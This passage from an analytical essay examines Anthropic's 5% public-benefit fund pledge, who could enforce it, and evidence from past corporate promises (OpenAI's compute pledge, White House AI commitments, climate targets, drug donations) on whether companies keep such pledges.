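| 1.5 times the baseline | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% | 5% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% | 5% |

Compounding is the more plausible reading, even though Anthropic's wording slightly favours the second one. The announcement mentions a single "set baseline" and doesn't say that the baseline moves up after each step. But the second reading reaches 101% in the last row, and a company can't give away more than all of itself, so the formula would need a ceiling, which the announcement doesn't mention. Someone who expected 41% would still have reason to complain about getting 15%.

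The announcement doesn't give the baseline either. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. If the baseline is the May figure, the first step comes at just under $1.45 trillion. The company passed that on its first day of trading, so at a value of $1.5 trillion the board may consider adding another $30 billion of shares. If the baseline is the value when the company went public, the first step comes at $2.25 trillion, and the board would have to wait until then.

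A third ambiguity is whether the formula restores the fund's stake to 5% after each sale of new shares or lets it be diluted like every other shareholder's, as the OpenAI Foundation's has been. Anthropic issued roughly 1.4 billion new shares in November. If the fund's 846.8 million shares were 5% of the company before that sale, they are about 4.6% now, unless Anthropic has added more.

"The company's value" needs a definition too. Selling shares raises a company's total value by the amount of cash it receives, even if the existing shares are worth no more than before. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that it will keep about $117 billion from its share sales. A company could also pass a step during a boom and fall back below it within weeks, before the board has met.

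All of this matters only if the board uses its discretion, and each step costs shareholders more than the last. If the steps compound from a baseline of $1.5 trillion, the first extra 2% is worth $45 billion when it falls due. The sixth is worth about $340 billion, because the company is by then worth about $17 trillion. The board would have to approve that sum after the windfall had arrived, and would face no penalty for refusing.

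### Why Anthropic chose an LLC

Anthropic says it wanted to be able to switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations". An LLC can do both. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote two experts who broadly support this reasoning. Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, says an LLC's owners have much more latitude. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, says an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not.

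The company also wanted to separate this giving from work that helps its business. It keeps safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits inside the company because they have commercial value as well as public benefits. The fund can pay for things that no business would, such as an income for people who have lost their jobs to AI.

But this freedom also removes most of the rules that would force the fund to pay out money. A private foundation with $70 billion would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year. An LLC doesn't have to distribute anything, and it has to disclose less. Mittendorf adds that payments outside traditional charity fall into a "gray area", because it may be hard to tell how the public benefits from them.

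Anthropic also still owns the shares through the LLC, so the 5% is so far smaller than it looks. Suppose a company has 100 shares, five held by a fund it owns and 95 held by investors. Because the investors own the company and the company owns the fund, the investors' 95 shares still represent the whole value of the business. Investors lose 5% only when the fund gives its five shares to someone else. Until then, a later board could close the fund and cancel the shares at no cost to investors, unless the fund's rules or a contract forbade it.

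Tax law treats the arrangement similarly. Anthropic gets no deduction for moving shares into the LLC and can claim one only when the shares reach a public charity. Mittendorf sees the announcement mainly as "an intention to do things in the future".

The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position because it is a separate charity that owns its shares, and California can enforce part of its agreement in court. It also owns a larger percentage of its company. If the steps compound, Anthropic's fund would pass the 26% that OpenAI gave its foundation only when Anthropic was worth about 86 times the baseline. With the May valuation as the baseline, that is $83 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the world produces in a year.

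### Who could hold the company to its word

The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably has the most power to make the fund grow. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner, and those four could approve another 2% even if the other three objected. If the four refused, the trust could replace them. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a larger fund costs them nothing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

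Still, Anthropic created the trust to help the company balance profit against its mission, not to enforce the pledge. That mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trustee could sincerely think that spending $45 billion on safety research would serve it better than making cash payments. The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew, so nobody outside the trust can replace them for being too lenient.

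The co-founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which elects the other three directors and decides most other matters that go to stockholders. If the vote on the fund took place after the share sale, they could approve the fund without anyone else's support, and could later approve its abolition the same way. The trust has no vote on such matters. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if the number of remaining founders, out of seven, stays below three for 90 days.

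The 80% pledge makes a founder's personal interest in the fund unusual. At $83 a share, a founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so adding 2% to the fund costs each founder about $400 million. About $320 million of that would have gone to the founder's own charities anyway. A founder who trusts those charities more than the company's choices might therefore vote against a bigger fund for unselfish reasons. If the founders also have a large say in how the fund is spent, the objection about chief executives who direct donations applies to them too, because they will have more money to direct if the company wins.

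Employees' Class E shares carry only limited votes, but Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust could therefore lose if it pushed for payments that both groups opposed. But employees can't use these votes to make the fund pay out, and a larger fund would lower the value of their own stock. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would give the trustees more freedom to act.

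Other investors have little influence. According to the filing, holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, mostly or entirely in nonvoting shares. If the fund gives away its $70 billion, they will bear roughly $10 billion and $9 billion of the cost.

None of these groups is the public, and the announcement names no recipient who could sue for the money. Anthropic concedes in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation doesn't make its directors directly accountable to outsiders. It created the trust for that reason, but someone hoping for a payment from the fund would have no more claim against the trustees than against the board.

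### Whether investors minded

The share sale is some evidence that a promise like this doesn't drive investors away. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares. The next day, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83. Demand was strong enough that the banks used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November.

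Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share sales, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that announcing the fund beforehand helped investors "know what they're buying". Investors apparently didn't mind the fund much, but nobody knows what they would have paid without it. If they expected the fund to give away all its shares, paying $83 a share was equivalent to paying about $87 for the same company with no fund, and an offer at $87 might have sold just as well. They may also have assumed that the board would never add the extra 2%.

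### What the timing suggests about motive

Anthropic had several reasons to want public goodwill in October. It was about to hold the largest share sale in history. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) and The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) both connect the pledge to increasingly negative public reactions to AI. Most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the announcement used jobs as its example. Politicians had been discussing public stakes in AI companies since June, and Altman had reportedly proposed the same 5% figure in July.

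There is also good evidence that the founders cared about giving long before this. In a talk that Pollard describes, Jared Kaplan recalled that he and Dario Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes do the most good. Amodei wrote about his own donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010, more than a decade before he co-founded Anthropic. The company matched early employees' donations three to one when its shares were worth far less. The co-founders made their 80% pledge before the company announced its fund.

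These earlier acts make it unlikely that Anthropic invented an interest in charity for the share sale. They don't explain why the company should give in addition to its founders, or why it chose 5% and that Sunday.

The date doesn't show the company's motive, because companies with different motives would choose the same date. A company that feared a tax would want to announce a gift while politicians were discussing one. A company that cared only about its mission would also want to act before the sale, since shareholders who knew about a gift when they bought have less ground to challenge it later. And a company with no strong feelings either way would still have to tell investors about a plan to give away 5% of its stock. The vague terms don't show much about motive either, since they suit executives who want praise while giving little, but also sincere donors who don't yet know what damage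 AI will do to jobs and want to keep their options open.

If the aim was to please the White House, it had limited success. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, responded by attacking the founders' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. He singled out a line in Amodei's 2010 post that said an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. People who dislike a donor's values may see a large fund under that donor's control as a threat, and a promise to spend nothing on politics doesn't address that concern.

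Experts on philanthropy were friendlier but reserved judgement. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment at a time when some billionaires were playing down the value of giving. He warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors, who assumed success in business had taught them how to give. He advised it to support nonprofits that already work well. But he found the plan too abstract to discuss in detail and said he would not get "too excited" until he saw evidence of what it was doing.

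Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "playing games" and of seeking public favour while "holding control and resisting disclosure". He is right that the company has kept control, since it owns the fund outright. His complaint about disclosure may be premature, because Anthropic promised more details of the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. It is harder to know whether the company was mainly seeking favour. The board's first decision on an extra 2% will be better evidence of that than the announcement, especially if Anthropic is not selling shares at the time and Congress is no longer interested in taking a stake.

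## Whether reputation holds companies to their pledges

Members of the public cannot make Anthropic's board add shares to the fund, but the board might add them anyway because people would trust the company less if it refused. Economists analyse this kind of pressure as a repeated game, in which people deal with a company year after year and stop trusting it once it cheats them.

Let V be what being trusted is worth to a company each year, and r the annual rate at which it discounts future money. If the company breaks a promise today, it loses V next year and every year after that, a loss worth V/r now. In return it saves the payment, τ × W, so a purely self-interested company keeps its word only if

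V/r ≥ τ × W.

Suppose being trusted is worth $500 million a year, the figure used earlier for the benefits of signing. At a discount rate of 10%, losing that forever costs $5 billion. The company would pay $1 billion to protect its reputation, but it would give up its reputation to avoid paying $100 billion. Trust would have to be worth $10 billion a year to make the larger payment worthwhile.

The condition is harder to meet when a payment is due every year, because a company that breaks its promise also avoids all later payments. Trust must then be worth at least (1 + r) times the payment each year. The company in the first worked example owed $158.8 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. If it owed that amount every year, it would pay only if trust were worth at least about $175 billion a year, or 8.7% of its profit.

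### Why a windfall strains a reputation

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner described a similar problem among cartels in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). Companies that have agreed to keep prices high are most tempted to undercut one another when demand is unusually strong, because the extra sales are large and the punishment comes later, when demand is back to normal. The cartel can survive by setting a lower price during the boom, which leaves its members less to gain by cheating. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, rates rise with profits, so a signatory has the most reason to refuse when its payment is largest.

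By the time a company has windfall profits to share, it may need less goodwill. A company whose AI does its research needs to recruit fewer people, and one with $1 trillion of profit can finance itself. Customers who depend on its products may have nowhere else to go.

On the other hand, a very profitable company has more sales to lose, so the value of trust may grow along with the windfall. The protests that King and Soule studied lowered share prices by about 0.4% to 1%. Breaking a promise worth $158.8 billion would be much bigger news, but to outweigh the money saved, it would have to do roughly nine times as much damage as the upper end of that range. A government could easily do that much harm with taxes or refused permits, but the company would then be paying mainly because it feared the state, not ordinary public disapproval.

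### What AI companies did with their earlier promises

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments covered matters such as safety testing, security and research on AI's risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications for evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

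The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence, so it may have kept some promises without disclosing it publicly. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. Eleven companies scored zero in that area.

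Companies seem to have done best where keeping a promise already served their interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government, and no company met the one for helping citizens understand the technology. Some high scores mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

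Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the companies did any of this because they had promised to. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and the researchers suggest that signatories of future commitments report after six months on what they have changed.

OpenAI made a more precise promise in the same month. It said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems smarter than people, and it set up a Superalignment team to do the work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to 20% and executives repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not comment. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions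 for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* adds that much of this computing power was on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI never told the team how it would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Under the third reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, and the closure left no recipient to complain. The team was part of the company that made the promise, much as Anthropic's fund belongs to Anthropic.

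Several safety researchers, including Jan Leike, left OpenAI over the episode. It doesn't seem to have frightened investors, who valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October, compared with $86 billion in the share sale planned for late 2023. Trust in OpenAI's promises may have fallen, but mostly among people who weren't financing it.

### Promises about workers, race and the climate

In August 2019, 181 chief executives from the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, signed a statement promising to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked companies that had signed who had approved the decision. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they report that 47 of the 48 that answered had not put the decision to their boards. An executive who expected the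 statement to change how the company was run would probably have asked the directors first.

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita read the governance documents of more than 100 of the signatories two years later. Many had updated their guidelines for directors, but the changes generally did not improve the position of anyone except shareholders. When shareholders asked companies how they were carrying out the statement, most replied that signing it had required no changes. The companies could fairly say that they had treated workers and suppliers well all along, and the study examined documents rather than behavior. But the statement contained no amount or deadline that anyone could have used to check that claim.

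Large promises can also be less generous than they sound. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, America's 50 largest public companies and their foundations promised a total of $49.5 billion for racial equity, by the Washington Post's count in August 2021. More than 90% of this was loans and investments from which the companies could profit, over half of it mortgages. Only $4.2 billion was grants. When the newspaper asked how much had gone out, 37 companies confirmed at least $1.7 billion. Some of the promises ran for up to ten years, so slow spending did not break them. A windfall contract would need to specify whether loans, discounts and free use of the company's AI count towards the pledged share. Otherwise, a company could lend $100 billion at a profit and claim to have given it away.

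The best evidence on whether anyone punishes companies for breaking promises comes from climate targets. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. About 61% met their targets, 9% missed them, and 31% stopped reporting on them. The pandemic reduced emissions in 2020, which must have helped some companies meet their targets.

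Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, only three received press coverage for it. The researchers found no significant fall in share prices, no worse environmental ratings and no increase in shareholder proposals about the environment. Yet the same companies had received better press coverage and better ratings when they announced the targets.

If a breach has probability p of becoming known, the company expects to lose only p × V/r by breaking its promise. If p is 3 in 88, the $5 billion reputation from the first example protects a promise worth no more than about $170 million. The press would certainly notice if a company refused to hand over $100 billion, but it might not notice if the company avoided the trigger by moving its profits elsewhere.

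### Two promises that drug companies kept

AstraZeneca agreed in 2020 to make a Covid-19 vaccine with the University of Oxford. It promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and to poorer countries permanently. Keeping this promise was expensive. Pfizer, which made no such promise, sold almost $37 billion of its own vaccine in 2021, while AstraZeneca's vaccine brought in about $4 billion.

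The weak point of AstraZeneca's promise was that the company could choose when it ended. In October 2020, the Financial Times reported on an agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer under which the pandemic period would end in July 2021 unless AstraZeneca decided in good faith that the pandemic was continuing. The company waited until November 2021 to announce that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders, while still supplying poorer countries at cost. It kept the promise for longer than it might have, but ended it 18 months before the World Health Organization, the obvious outside authority, declared the global emergency over in May 2023.

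Buyers also had trouble checking what "at cost" meant. South Africa paid $5.25 a dose for an early shipment from a licensed manufacturer in India, more than twice the reported price in the European Union.

Merck's promise has lasted much longer. In 1987 the company promised to donate Mectizan, its river blindness drug, to everyone who needed it for as long as necessary. It has since given away billions of treatments. The people at risk could not have paid for the drug, so Merck gave up few sales. AstraZeneca gave up far more, and its promise to richer countries lasted less than two years.

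### What the kept promises have in common

The table compares these promises by their terms and by who could make trouble for the company.

| Promise | Amount and end date | Outsider who could impose a cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Neither | Nobody with a set role | Average score of 53% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | 20% over four years, with no agreed way to count it | Nobody | Reportedly 1% to 2% before the team closed |
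| Business Roundtable, 2019 | Neither | Nobody with a set role | Little change in governance documents |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | Both | Usually nobody | About 61% met |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine, 2020 | No profit until the pandemic ended | Oxford, and governments with supply contracts | Kept until late 2021, and for longer in poorer countries |
| Merck's Mectizan, 1987 | No limit on either | Health agencies could complain publicly | Still in force |

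A breach is easier to prove when a pledge gives a clear number, a date and a named payer, and outsiders can discover it when the data are published. But the emissions targets had all three, and 39% of the companies still missed them or stopped reporting. Merck named neither an amount nor an end date and has kept its word for almost 40 years. These features seem to help, but they aren't enough to make a company keep its promise, and a company that wants to keep it can do so without some of them.

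An outsider with power over the company seems to matter more than reputation. SK hynix paid out its enormous bonus pool because its unions had a contract, and the firmest promises about electricity bills came from state regulators rather than the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. OpenAI's profit cap specified a number and a recipient, but it had no independent outsider to defend it.

The evidence is too thin to show that having an outside enforcer made companies keep their promises. Companies that intend to pay are probably more willing to accept precise terms and an enforcer, so they might have paid without either. Promises that cost little are also easier to keep, whatever their wording. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare many similar promises, some with an outside enforcer and some without, where the reason for the difference had nothing to do with the companies' intentions.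 No study of AI pledges comes close to making that comparison, and none of the cases here involved a payment of $100 billion.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The two-page text calls for four layers of checks on the most advanced models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the work.

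None of these terms concerns sharing gains, so a company could carry out all four layers in full and still keep all of a windfall. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump said technology companies would contribute to the areas around their data centres, but he was defending data centre construction rather than describing the Accord.

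The Accord is still a useful test of whether these companies do what they say. It creates no legal duties, and the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for misleading their customers.

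Since then the government has followed up more closely than it did in 2023. Its AI task force began work in October and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and they agreed on dates. By 31 December each company must form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, and minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

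The companies' commitment on the last item is less firm. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reports years later. The auditors report to the board committee, so the public depends on what the company chooses to release.

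All six companies will probably meet the first deadlines. Hiring a team and an auditor costs very little, and they need the administration's goodwill for export licences and government contracts. If compliance costs $50 million a year and good relations with Washington are worth $500 million a year, the repeated game predicts that they will comply. Meeting the deadlines would therefore be almost no evidence that a company would keep a promise to give away $100 billion. Missing one would be much stronger evidence that it wouldn't, because a company that won't keep a cheap promise to a government it depends on is unlikely to keep an expensive one to the public.
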